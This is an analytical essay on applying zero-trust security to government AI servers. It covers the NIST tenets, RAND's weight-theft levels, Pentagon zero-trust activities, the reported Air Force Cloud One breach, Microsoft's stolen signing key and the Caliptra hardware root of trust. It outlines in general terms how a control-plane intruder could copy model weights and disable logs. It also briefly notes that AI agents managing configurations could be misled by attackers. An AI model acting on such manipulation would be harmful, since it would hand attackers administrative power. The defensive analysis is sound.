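# Zero-trust security for government AI infrastructure, from the chip to the application

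## What zero trust means and what an AI server is made of

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which no user, device or program gets access to anything merely because it is inside an organisation's network. For each request, a zero-trust system checks the requester's identity and the condition of the device against a written policy. In the United States, Executive Order 14028 of 2021 required federal agencies to adopt the approach, and a later memorandum extended the requirement to systems that handle defence and intelligence work.

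Governments now run large AI models, some of them on secret material. The servers have many layers of hardware and software, and an attacker could take over any layer. Zero trust began as a way to organize networks, so applying it to these servers means asking how far down the layers can be checked.

### The perimeter and its weakness

The older model puts the defences at the edge of the network. Firewalls and monitored gateways separate the internal network from the internet, and anyone who logs in on the inside can reach a broad range of machines and files. In *No More Chewy Centers*, the report for the research firm Forrester that introduced the zero trust model, Kindervag (2010) cited an old saying in the trade that a network should be like an M&M, crunchy outside and soft in the middle. The problem with this design is that an intruder who gets past the edge can move from machine to machine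 (lateral movement) with little to stop them.

A firewall cannot distinguish a thief using a working password from the employee it belongs to, and an insider is already behind the firewall. Kindervag's main case combines both threats. Philip Cummings worked in 1999 and 2000 on the help desk of TeleData Communications, which supplied software for the big American credit bureaus, and the job gave him the clients' passwords and subscription codes. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He set up a laptop that let his partners download reports automatically, and the downloads continued until 2002, although he had left the company in 2000. Ford Motor Credit, a customer, noticed the theft after it reviewed its bills and heard complaints from people whose identities the ring had stolen. Neither his employer nor the bureaus had noticed. The US government put the total at about 30,000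 stolen identities and at least $2.7 million in direct losses.

Kindervag proposed securing access to every resource, wherever the request comes from; giving each person the least privilege the job needs and strictly enforcing that limit; and inspecting and logging all traffic, including internal traffic. These proposals reflected a broader objection to how the word "trust" was used. Firewalls of the time labelled one port "trusted" and another "untrusted", treating traffic according to the port it arrived on, even though a packet carries only a claim about who sent it, which may be forged.

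The idea of zero trust is older than the name. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to "black core", a Pentagon plan to secure individual transactions instead of the network's edge, and to the Jericho Forum, which publicised the limits of perimeter defences in 2004. NIST wrote its document for civilian, unclassified systems, but the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), written for the Pentagon, its contractors and the operators of national security systems, lists it among its foundations. The NSA also describes zero trust as an addition to perimeter defences.

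### The tenets, and the path of one request

NIST defines zero trust as a set of ideas for reducing uncertainty when a system makes access decisions, request by request, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Seven tenets fill this out:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication gets the same protection, whether it starts inside the organisation's network or outside.
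3. Access comes one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs, and access to one resource does not carry over to another.
4. A dynamic policy decides, using the identity of the requester, the application, the state of the device and, where useful, behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day.
5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security condition of all its devices, and takes none of them to be sound by nature.
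6. Authentication (who is asking?) and authorisation (may they have this?) come before access, and recur while it lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call these an ideal, and expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter for some time.

In a zero-trust system, a policy decision point decides whether to allow each request, and a policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends it to the enforcement point.

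In a typical case, an analyst with an agency laptop wants to use a language model that runs on an agency server. The steps are the same as in NIST's own example, which has a personnel database in place of the model. A small program on the laptop, the agent, forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine looks up the analyst's account and privileges. It compares the observable state of the laptop, such as its operating system version, patches and location, with the agency's record of that laptop. It also checks reports of current threats and the minimum requirements for using the model. If the engine approves the request, the administrator sends the agent and a gateway in front of the server the details they need to connect, such as a network address and a session key, and the two open an encrypted channel. The channel closes when the analyst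 finishes, or sooner if the session times out or the analyst fails to reauthenticate. The administrator's commands travel over the control plane, meaning the systems that configure and administer all the others, separately from the prompts and answers.

Under zero trust, the laptop used by Cummings's partners would probably have failed the device check, and the privileges behind the codes should have ended when he left. Zero trust might not have stopped him in his first months, when he was still an employee using access that his job required. Rose and colleagues concede that someone with valid credentials and a valid device can still reach whatever that account is allowed to reach. Zero trust removes free access to everything else and gives defenders a better chance of noticing odd behaviour.

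It also creates a new target for attack. Every connection depends on the policy engine and the policy administrator, so a person who can edit the engine's rules, or an intruder who controls the administrator, can open connections that the policy forbids. NIST's remedy is to configure these components carefully and to log and audit every change. The document offers only a warning about software agents that help run the security system. How they should authenticate themselves was an open question in 2020, and an attacker might trick one into acting on the attacker's behalf.

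Some trust remains even after access is checked, as in an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint counts as screened. NIST calls such an area an implicit trust zone, and the checkpoint has no further control over anyone inside it. Zero trust aims to shrink the zone by moving the checkpoint closer to the aircraft. For the analyst's language model, the checkpoint is the gateway and the zone is the server behind it, which still contains many components.

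### The layers of an AI server

The bottom layer consists of chips. A central processor runs ordinary programs, while accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), do the model's heavy arithmetic. Accelerators have their own memory, which holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) while the model runs.

The next component is firmware, the code that starts the hardware before any operating system is running. It is stored on the circuit board and inside individual devices. Servers usually also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer with its own processor, software and often its own network port. Technicians use it to remotely restart a crashed machine, monitor temperatures or install new firmware. The BMC works even when the server is switched off, which makes it very convenient but also one of the most dangerous parts of the machine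 for an attacker to control.

A hypervisor may run above the firmware and divide one physical machine into several virtual ones. An operating system manages files and memory and contains the drivers that let programs use the accelerators. The model server runs on the operating system, where it loads the weights, takes in prompts and returns the model's output. The application is the part the analyst sees, perhaps a chat window or a search tool. It selects which documents go into the prompt, and often it must also enforce who may see which document.

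Each layer gets most of its information about the machine from the layer below, so a compromised layer can give false information to the layers above it. Suppose an application must confirm that the model's weights are the approved ones. It reads the file, computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes) and compares the result with the approved value. But the application reads the file through the operating system. A compromised operating system can return the approved file for the hash and then load an altered one into the accelerators. The hashes match and the log records a match, but the analyst is using the altered model.

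Sony BMG used a trick of this kind in 2005, when copy-protection software on its music CDs altered Windows to hide files whose names began with a certain prefix from directory listings. A virus scanner that relied on Windows for its list of files would miss them. A hypervisor can similarly give an operating system false information, because it controls the memory in which the operating system runs. Malicious firmware can in turn alter a hypervisor as it loads. Encrypting network traffic doesn't protect the prompt from these attacks, because on an ordinary server the prompt must be in readable form when the model server processes it.

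### Where the checking stops

NIST's request path has the same gap at the other end. The policy engine gets much of its information about the laptop's state from software running on that laptop. A designer can add, for example, firmware that verifies the operating system and then a chip that verifies the firmware, but each added component could itself be faulty or hostile and would need its own check. Because this could continue indefinitely, the designer eventually has to assume that some component works.

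So the name is an overstatement. Rose and colleagues rule out *implicit* trust, the kind that comes with a network address or ownership of the device, and they state that uncertainty can be reduced but not eliminated. A system that trusted nothing could not approve any request, because no evidence would count in the request's favour. To let a system approve requests without implicit trust, its designers have to name the things they rely on, ideally only a few, and give a reason for each.

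The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Its contents depend on the guarantee. For "only cleared analysts can query the model", it includes the policy engine, the identity database and the gateway, and for "nobody can copy the weights", it also includes the accelerator's firmware. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, because a part belongs to the base if its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not anyone has good grounds for relying on it.

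The root of trust is a small piece of hardware and fixed code that the designers assume is correct, and all later checks depend on it. They keep it small so that people can examine all of it, and they put it in hardware so that an attacker who controls the software above cannot rewrite it.

Attestation is a signed report that a machine sends to a remote party to show what hardware it is and what software it started with. The signing key ultimately depends on a secret in the hardware, and the remote party compares the report with the values it expects. A good report is evidence that approved software started, but not that the software is free of flaws or that no intruder has got into it since.

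A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that keeps code and data isolated from the machine's own operating system and administrators. Together with attestation, it makes confidential computing possible, in which the owner of the data or model weights releases the keys only after checking the attestation report. The owner then doesn't have to trust the operating system outside the TEE to keep the data or weights secret, but still has to trust the processor, its firmware and its manufacturer.

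### What needs protecting, and from whom

A government AI system has at least three things worth attacking: the weights, the data and the answers.

Weights matter because whoever copies them has the model. The fullest public analysis of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND that draws on interviews with 32 experts. RAND (2024) cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, against less than half a cent to run a model on a thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids the training cost, pays only to run the model, and can use it without restrictions or monitoring. Thieves may also target the know-how behind a model, which is harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this know-how and makes compartmentalisation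 the central principle, because a valuable technique can leak in a short conversation.

Government systems may hold classified data. The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its disclosure could do to national security. Some classified information is also placed in a compartment, which only people with specific approval may see, whatever clearance they hold. A SCIF, or Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, is a room or building that the government has accredited for its most closely guarded intelligence.

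The third target is the integrity of the outputs. An adversary who steals nothing may still alter the weights, the documents or the prompts so that an analyst gets a wrong answer and acts on it. RAND's 2024 report deals with theft of the weights and deliberately excludes the model's integrity and attacks such as poisoned training data. Many of the defences against theft also help protect integrity, but a facility could meet one of RAND's levels and still give its users no assurance that the answers are sound.

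Nevo and colleagues rank attackers by the effort behind a single operation, using five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each capacity has a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | Effort behind one operation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
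| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money but real access | SL3 |
| OC4 | State-backed group on a standard operation | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The definition of SL5 is weaker than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the matching attacker, or at least most of that attacker's operations, but one could only "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5 can do so.

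Nevo and colleagues count 38 distinct attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. For each, they estimate the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company. For social engineering (talking or tricking people into giving access), the chance is above 80 percent from OC3 upwards. For bribery, it rises from at most 20 percent for OC2 to between 60 and 80 percent for OC3. For breaking the physical security of hardware, on which a root of trust depends, it stays at 20 percent or less up to OC3, then rises to between 20 and 40 percent for OC4 and between 40 and 60 percent for OC5. These are rounded expert opinions, and they deserve less confidence for strong attackers, which matter most to a government. The experts largely agreed about weak attackers, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop even the strongest, while others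 thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Zero trust is one of dozens of requirements in this scheme. Each level from SL1 to SL4 requires a higher grade on the zero trust maturity model of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, rising from "Traditional" through "Initial" and "Advanced" to "Optimal", the highest. SL5 keeps that grade and adds mainly isolation and tighter control of hardware, suppliers and people. Even at SL4, RAND no longer accepts software assurances or general-purpose hardware where security is critical, and wants the key assumptions built into specialised hardware. It also asks for redundancy in case an assumption fails, with two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Treating zero trust as one requirement among many seems right, because checking every request works very well against a stolen password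 but does nothing about a chip that someone altered before delivery.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion about a narrower case, facilities that only run trained models. It finds that proven technology is enough to build them today, provided that connectivity is limited, software is fixed and physical access is restricted. So far this is only a design, and the report recommends starting detailed engineering and prototypes now.

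## The Pentagon's zero trust program and the reported Cloud One breach

RAND treats zero trust as one requirement among dozens, while the Pentagon has a separate program for it. The program gives every military service and defence agency a numbered list of tasks, the first part of which is due by 30 September 2027. Ten months before that deadline, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, an Air Force cloud platform with a zero-trust design. One Reuters source said the hackers had reached the control plane.

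### Seven pillars and 152 activities

The Pentagon's Zero Trust Strategy, from October 2022, divides the work into seven pillars. Each pillar contains capabilities, such as multi-factor authentication, and each capability consists of activities, the individual tasks that an organisation carries out and reports. Of the 152 activities, 91 make up the target level, which everyone has to reach, and 61 make up the advanced level. A count of the target-level titles in the NSA primer gives this distribution:

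| Pillar | Target-level activities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | Deny users access by default |
| Device | 14 | Install tools for tracking flaws and patches |
| Application and workload | 12 | Approve binaries and code |
| Data | 17 | Define standards for tagging data |
| Network and environment | 10 | Divide the network into small zones with checks between them |
| Automation and orchestration | 13 | Take stock of existing policies |
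| Visibility and analytics | 12 | Analyse logs |

An organisation can meet the target-level deadline with several important controls only partly built, because 15 of the 91 activities are a "Part 1" whose later parts lie outside the target level. These include rule-based access, manual data tagging and the enterprise identity provider, the central service that verifies users' identities.

The deadline, which Harper (2026) calls self-imposed in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, is the end of fiscal 2027. The Pentagon's 2022 roadmap allows five more years for the advanced activities, to the end of fiscal 2032. Officials planned a second version of the strategy for early 2026, but it is unclear whether they have published it. The NSA's January 2026 primer still relies on version 1.0, and Harper's November 2026 account of the deadline doesn't mention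 a newer version. A new version could change both the counts and the dates.

The strategy gives little detail on method, so the NSA wrote three phases of guidelines for the target level. The 14 activities of the Discovery phase produce an inventory of an organisation's data, applications and devices, and of the people and programs that use them. The inventory has to come first because an organisation that blocks everything by default without knowing what it runs will block its own work. The 36 activities of Phase One refine the inventory and lay a secure foundation. In the 41 activities of Phase Two, organisations begin to connect their separate zero-trust products so that an alert from one can change a decision made by another. The NSA describes the phases as a way to organise the work and expects organisations to adapt them. Phases Three and Four would cover the advanced level, but the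 NSA has said only that it may write those guidelines later.

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton heads the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which operates much of the Pentagon's shared network. Harper reports that Stanton told a conference in November 2026 that it was "a dream" to drop a complex zero-trust environment on a military command and expect people to operate it without training. He also said that a corps commander using SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret material, might choose to accept poorly checked data to meet the needs of a battle. Stanton wants a design that allows this within the commander's own area but requires any data leaving that area to pass through a security device, so that the rest of the network doesn't share the risk.

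### Two activities on an AI server

The activities cover all military computing, including AI servers. Activity 2.2.1 introduces "comply-to-connect", a check that a machine must pass before it can use the network. When a technician plugs in a new GPU server, for example, the network switch first puts it in a quarantine zone, where it can reach little more than an update service. The comply-to-connect tool identifies the server, ideally by a digital certificate of the kind that activity 2.1.2 covers. It then inspects the server, usually through an agent that runs on the server's operating system. The agent reports the system's version, any missing patches and whether the antivirus is running, and the tool compares the report with the agency's policy.

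If the server passes, the switch moves it to a zone where it can fetch the model weights. If it later falls behind on patches, the switch can move it back. Other target-level activities connect antivirus and intrusion-detection tools to the same check, so the server can also lose access if it has a suspicious program on it. The check is one of the fifteen activities that stop at Part 1, which only requires organisations to begin, with basic checks in low-risk and test environments.

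Activity 3.3.1, on approved binaries and code, covers the software that the server runs once it has joined. (A binary is a program in the form a processor executes.) The organisation assesses the supplier, puts the software it accepts in a repository it controls, and has its teams install from there. For each program it keeps a bill of materials, which lists the components inside, and it checks these against databases of known flaws. This is useful for model servers because they often depend on hundreds of open-source packages. When someone finds a flaw in one, the agency can look up which machines use that package instead of searching each machine. Activity 2.3.3 then applies the approved list on the machine itself. Application control stops unlisted programs from running, and file-integrity monitoring raises an alarm if an important file changes.

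Model weights are data, so a rule about binaries and code may not cover them. But some model file formats can carry commands that run on the computer that loads them. The best-known example is Python's pickle format, long a common way to share models. A careful agency would put a file of weights through the same approval as a program and record its hash.

Both activities get their evidence through the operating system. The comply-to-connect agent queries it for installed patches, and the file monitor reads files through it, so a compromised operating system could return false data to both. The program offers very little below the operating system. None of the 91 titles includes the terms firmware, boot, attestation or baseboard management controller.

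Two activities come close to verifying firmware. Patch management tools (2.5.1) often list firmware versions, but they usually read the version from the firmware itself, and altered firmware can report the expected number. A device's certificate (2.1.2) is stronger evidence if its private key is stored in a security chip, because an intruder then cannot copy the key to another machine. But the key only identifies the machine, and a machine with malicious firmware still has its key. The US government does give advice on these lower layers elsewhere, including 2023 guidance from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on hardening baseboard management controllers. An agency that completed only the listed activities could have good control over who reaches its AI servers but no independent evidence of what code ran when they started.

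### What is known about the Cloud One breach

The Air Force started Cloud One in 2017 as a shared platform for running its applications on the commercial clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. One of the applications, Cloud-Based Command and Control, combines air-defence radar with other data from across North America. Another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. In 2023 the platform's leaders wrote that they had a "100% success rate" against attempts to break in.

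The fullest account of the intrusion is The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story that broke the news on 27 November. Reuters spoke to five anonymous people, and the number supporting each claim varies. An Associated Press story published the next day, carried by ABC News as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), is a less alarming account based on one anonymous source.

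| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Hackers breached Cloud One | Three Reuters sources and the AP source |
| They exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane | One Reuters source |
| Discovery came "within the past month or so", during upgrade work | Two Reuters sources |
| The hackers got in during early 2026 | The AP source |
| Investigators called in Cyber Command to assess the damage | One Reuters source |
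| The move of more applications to Cloud One has paused | Three Reuters sources |
| Some users lost their administrator rights | One Reuters source |
| No classified or mission-critical system was affected | The AP source |

Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, which flaw they used, how far they got or whether they took any data.

No official has confirmed any of this. The Air Force told Reuters that it does not comment on the security of specific systems, and has since repeated this to other outlets. The New Indian Express' *US military says cyber systems secure after reports of Air Force hack* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the military denied any problem with its computer security. Another version of the AFP report, Gulf News' *Pentagon refuses to confirm reported hack of Air Force cloud system*, adds that the Pentagon would not discuss the status of its networks. A general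 assurance that systems are secure does not rule out a breach that defenders have since contained.

Ryan McArthur, an official in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, came closest to admitting the breach. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that he declined to comment but said that officials were "actively working through their issues" and that the reporting relied on "leaked information that shouldn't have gone out". Because people do not normally call an invented story a leak, his remark and the agreement among Reuters' sources make it very likely that some intrusion took place. It is harder to tell how many independent sources confirmed it. The New Indian Express notes that a trade outlet, Federal News Network, also confirmed the breach through a "person familiar with the incident", but AP describes its own source in almost the same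 words, so they could be the same person.

Only one source reports that the attackers gained access to the control plane, which is the most important claim for zero trust. The claim is plausible because defenders would probably pause migrations and remove administrator rights if they had lost confidence in the platform's administration. But a cautious team might do the same after a smaller intrusion, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

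The accounts also differ on timing. Reuters' sources date the discovery to roughly late October or November 2026, whereas Bernstein says it came "earlier this year", while contractors were patching a vulnerability. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) credits Reuters with reporting that the intruders had entered earlier in the year, but the Reuters story in The Straits Times gives no date of entry. That date comes from AP's source. If AP's source is right about the entry and Reuters' sources are right about the discovery, the hackers had access for between seven and eleven months and were discovered through an upgrade, not through the monitoring that zero trust prescribes.

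It is also unclear which contractor ran Cloud One at the time of the reported breach. Reuters reported that Leidos took over from SAIC in 2025, while a Leidos spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the handover happened in May, without giving a year. If the spokesperson meant May 2026, an intruder who got in during the first months of that year would have entered under SAIC and remained through the handover to Leidos.

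Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer until he resigned in 2021, told DefenseScoop that the service should detect such intrusions in minutes. He has a stake in the matter because he set the monitoring requirements that he says the Air Force failed to maintain. Neither he nor the other experts in the article claimed inside knowledge of the case. Still, his complaint about speed holds if the two dates are even roughly correct. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that nobody can recover from an attack they don't know about.

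Opinions on the damage vary too. AP's source called the breach a "minor nuisance" and said the military had already mitigated the threat, although two White House councils were still investigating. Taylar Rajic, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued in DefenseScoop that personnel and logistics data are valuable to an adversary even when unclassified. Her argument is convincing because the movement of spare parts and munitions can reveal what a force is preparing to do. She also asked how well the military protects its classified systems if hackers reached this data "so easily". This concern is less convincing because nobody has reported how easy the attack was, and classified systems run on separate networks.

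### Why a control plane concentrates trust

Administrators use a cloud's control plane to create virtual machines, attach disks, set network rules, add users and assign their rights. They need these powers, so zero trust leaves the powers in place and checks the people who use them. But the checks are software that people also configure through the control plane.

An intruder who has taken over the control plane can steal a language model's weights without going through the gateway that the analyst in the previous section uses. One command copies the disk that holds the weights, and another attaches the copy to a machine in a different account. The gateway can't block this because it never receives a request. If the disk is encrypted, the intruder can try to grant the new machine permission to use the key, since clouds usually manage those permissions in the control plane as well. Alternatively,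 the intruder can create a new user with full rights and log in normally. The policy engine will correctly approve the request, because its records list this user as entitled to the model. The intruder may also be able to switch off the logs.

Micro-segmentation, which the Pentagon requires at the target level, does not help here for the same reason. It divides the network into small zones so that someone who takes over one machine cannot move to the next. But the zone boundaries are set in a configuration, and whoever controls it can redraw them through the control plane, which the Reuters source compared to a universal remote.

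The Pentagon's program addresses part of this problem. Activity 5.2.3 separates traffic into control, management and data planes, so that an analyst's laptop, or a hacker who has taken it over, cannot send messages to the administrative systems. Activities 1.4.1 and 1.4.2 move privileged users, such as administrators, to a dedicated system for managing their access. These activities make the control plane harder to reach, but they don't reduce what someone can do from inside it. A flaw in the control plane's own software, like the one Reuters' source described, can also let an attacker in without passing the administrator check.

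Central administration also has advantages, which is why the Pentagon is building more of it. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that DISA is looking for a company to build a Pentagon-wide prototype for managing identities, credentials and access. DISA calls this the "critical first layer" of the department's zero-trust architecture. With a single identity service, one administrator can cancel a departing employee's access everywhere at once. With dozens of separate services, someone will probably forget one. Nobody canceled Philip Cummings's access when he left TeleData. However, an intruder in the central service can also grant access everywhere at once.

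The more promising remedies keep the central service but split the authority within it. An agency can require two people to approve any change to access policy and grant administrators their rights for only an hour at a time. It can also store logs where nobody can erase them from the control plane, and keep the keys to its most sensitive data in separate hardware that won't release them on an administrator's command alone. All of these measures slow down legitimate work. The last only moves the trust to the separate hardware, though that hardware can be much smaller than a cloud and therefore easier to examine.

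According to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, Air Force staff could not update applications already running on Cloud One after the breach was discovered, just as the technology industry was disclosing a new batch of serious flaws. If the defenders froze changes because they no longer trusted the control plane, they lost the means to patch everything that depends on it.

Cloud One runs on four commercial clouds, each with its own control plane, and the Air Force has its own layer of common services above them. The Reuters source did not specify which of these was breached. A flaw in the Air Force's layer would be a matter for the Air Force and its contractor, but a flaw in Amazon's or Microsoft's control plane would also threaten other customers. Microsoft declined to comment to DefenseScoop and the other three vendors did not reply by publication, which neither confirms nor rules out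 a breach of their systems.

Harper reports that Stanton thinks the Pentagon must let AI agents defend its networks and must automate configuration changes, because human operators will not keep pace with attackers who use AI. Stanton added that automation would be dangerous in an environment as complicated as the present one, and he wants to standardise the environment first. An agent that changes configurations needs access to a control plane, so an attacker who can mislead the agent gains some of the power that access provides without breaking in.

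### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

The best-documented theft of this kind of power happened in 2023, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, published its findings on it in 2024. Hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and whom the board linked to China, obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer email accounts. A token is a short digital statement that a certain user has logged in. The mail service checks Microsoft's signature on the token instead of checking the password again, so anyone with the signing key can produce a token for any user the key covers.

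This key should not have worked for government accounts, because Microsoft signs tokens for consumers and organisations with different keys. But in 2018 Microsoft began publishing both sets of keys in one place to make it easier for developers to support both kinds of user. The developers of its mail service assumed that a standard software library checked which kind of account a key was valid for. The library did not, so the mail service accepted a consumer key for an organisation's mailbox.

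The hackers used forged tokens to read mail in the accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. It had stopped replacing its consumer keys after a manual replacement caused an outage, and it had no automatic system for replacing them. The company still could not explain how the hackers got the key. It first suggested that the key had ended up in a file created when a program crashed, then acknowledged that it had found no such file. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture.

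If the account of Cloud One is right, the attackers in both cases gained control of something that the security checks rely on. Stronger passwords or a second login step at the State Department would have made no difference in 2023, because the cloud service accepted the forged tokens as proof that the user had already logged in. A stolen signing key lets a thief impersonate users but does not by itself let them change the cloud's configuration, while access to the control plane could allow both.

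The discovery of the theft is more encouraging for zero trust. State Department staff had written their own rule to flag unusual mailbox access, and it raised an alarm in June 2023. The rule depended on logs included in a more expensive licence that the department paid for, but many other victims had no such logs. Collecting as much information as possible, NIST's last tenet, helped expose the theft even though the access check had failed completely. Microsoft later made more logs available without the higher fee. In 2025 it said it had moved the service that signs consumer tokens to confidential virtual machines, which protect a key from the computer's own administrators.

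### Can a zero-trust system fail without a policy failure?

Kindervag, who now works for the security company Illumio, told Bernstein in December 2026 that when something that "calls itself zero trust" fails, the cause is a policy mistake. He was speaking generally and did not mention Cloud One. He also complained that many people in government think of zero trust as a checklist, when it is a strategy.

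If "policy" covers every decision anyone made about the system, including which software to buy and how soon to patch it, then any breach is a policy failure by definition. No evidence could then count against his reply, and it would not help an agency decide whether to adopt zero trust. The words "calls itself" also make the reply hard to disprove, because someone can always say that a system that failed was never truly zero trust.

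The claim can be tested if "policy" is narrowed to mean the access rules that the policy decision point applies. The claim is then that before every breach, the organisation could have written a rule that would have stopped the intruder and still let its staff do their work.

The Microsoft theft fits this version badly. Microsoft intended the right rule, that only keys for organisations could open organisations' mailboxes, but its code failed to apply it. Kindervag could answer that Microsoft also broke a rule about retiring old keys, and that following it would have made this key useless by 2023. That is true, but the answer relies on the broader meaning of policy, because managing keys is different from deciding who may access what.

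Investigators may know where the attack on Cloud One came from, but they have not made it public. If the flawed part of the control plane accepted connections from the open internet, or from thousands of ordinary users, a stricter rule could have kept the hackers from reaching it, and Kindervag would be right. But if the hackers attacked from an administrator's machine, using an account and a connection that the administrator needed every day, a rule that blocked them would also have blocked the administrator.

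Other cases already refute the narrow version. If someone alters a chip or its firmware before delivery, the attack need not pass through an access request, so there is no rule to write. Kindervag's reply is either empty or false as a general claim about why systems fail. It is more useful as advice to investigators, who should look for a rule that would have helped before they blame the technology.

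### Plans, audits and attacks

Kindervag's complaint about checklists has some force against a program that counts 152 activities. But an organisation with millions of users needs something it can count, and civilian agencies have had trouble with much simpler requirements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the zero-trust plans of 22 civilian agencies. Its report, *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), published on 18 November, finds that as of August only five had fully addressed the guidance GAO selected from the White House budget office and NIST, although almost all of the 22 had some kind of plan.

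GAO made 40 recommendations to the 17 agencies. Thirteen agencies agreed with them, and four took no position. Many of the gaps are basic. Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services had not fully identified the "actors" in their systems, meaning the users and programs that request access. An agency cannot write rules for programs it doesn't know it has, and AI agents will add to the number of programs it must identify. Health and Human Services also lacked a fully documented plan for the whole department and received six recommendations. Homeland Security had not recorded a maturity level for every one of its most important systems on the scale developed by CISA, which is part of the department.

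Agency officials cited limited staff and money among their reasons. GAO warns that agencies with incomplete plans may not put their resources where they are needed. But its audit compared plans with guidance and did not test whether systems could be broken into, so the results may not reflect how secure an agency's systems are. The audit also excludes the Pentagon, so its numbers can't be used to estimate how many military systems will reach the target level on time.

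A better test is to have skilled people attack the system. In a red-team test they try to break in as an enemy would, and in a purple-team test they work with the defenders. The Pentagon uses both in its zero-trust program but has published few details. The best-known result is for Flank Speed, the Navy's Microsoft 365 office cloud. After testing, the Navy announced in 2024 that Flank Speed met all 91 target-level activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones.

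This is good evidence that a large organisation can put the whole list into practice, at least for email and documents on a modern commercial cloud. It is weaker evidence about resistance to attack, because a score of 151 out of 152 measures how many controls are in place, not how hard they are to defeat. Flank Speed also depends on Microsoft for its control plane and its login tokens. Even if every control passed a test inside the Navy's part of the cloud, the test could miss a failure like the one in 2023, when the stolen key belonged to Microsoft and its customers could not have protected it.

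## Chip and firmware: the Caliptra root of trust and the MegaRAC flaw

The Pentagon's target-level activities check very little below the operating system. Independent evidence about those layers has to come from the hardware. A server chip can supply it with a root of trust, a small block of circuitry that starts first, then checks and records what runs after it. Caliptra is a good example because it is an open-source design with public code and specifications, while many other roots of trust are proprietary.

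AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed Caliptra through the Open Compute Project, in which companies share designs for data-centre hardware. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source group, now hosts the code. Its Caliptra 2.0 specification (2025) lists commitments to use the design in AMD's server processors and in Google's and Microsoft's cloud chips. The design is meant for any data-centre chip that handles users' data, including GPUs, network cards and storage drives. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and finishes its start-up work in less than 200 milliseconds.

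### What happens at power-on

Caliptra has its own small processor, which is among the first parts of the chip to start. It runs fixed code from read-only memory that the factory builds into the silicon, so nobody can change the code afterwards. A companion document, the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes the sequence:

1. The fixed code clears its memory and tests its cryptographic circuits on inputs with known answers.
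2. It decrypts a 512-bit device secret stored in fuses, which are tiny elements that a factory can change only once. It derives the chip's identity keys from the secret and then erases its working copy.
3. It receives the first piece of changeable firmware and checks the signatures on it.
4. It hashes the firmware and the chip's security settings, and adds the results to a protected register.
5. It derives a new signing key from its current secret and the contents of that register, certifies the new key and erases the old one.
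6. It starts the firmware, which can now use the new key.

Permanently storing full public keys would take too many fuses, so for the signature check in step 3, the fuses hold only a hash of the manufacturer's list of approved keys. The firmware package includes the list itself. Caliptra hashes the list, compares the result with the stored hash, and confirms that the signing key is on the list and isn't marked as revoked in the fuses.

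The signature covers only a short header. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains a hash of each piece of firmware. If someone changes one byte in a piece of firmware, that piece's hash no longer matches the table. Changing the table to fit would break the match with the header, and changing the header would invalidate the signature.

The chip's owner can also sign its firmware. If a hash of the owner's key is in the fuses, Caliptra runs only firmware signed by both the manufacturer and the owner. An agency could use this to keep new firmware off its AI servers until its own engineers have reviewed it.

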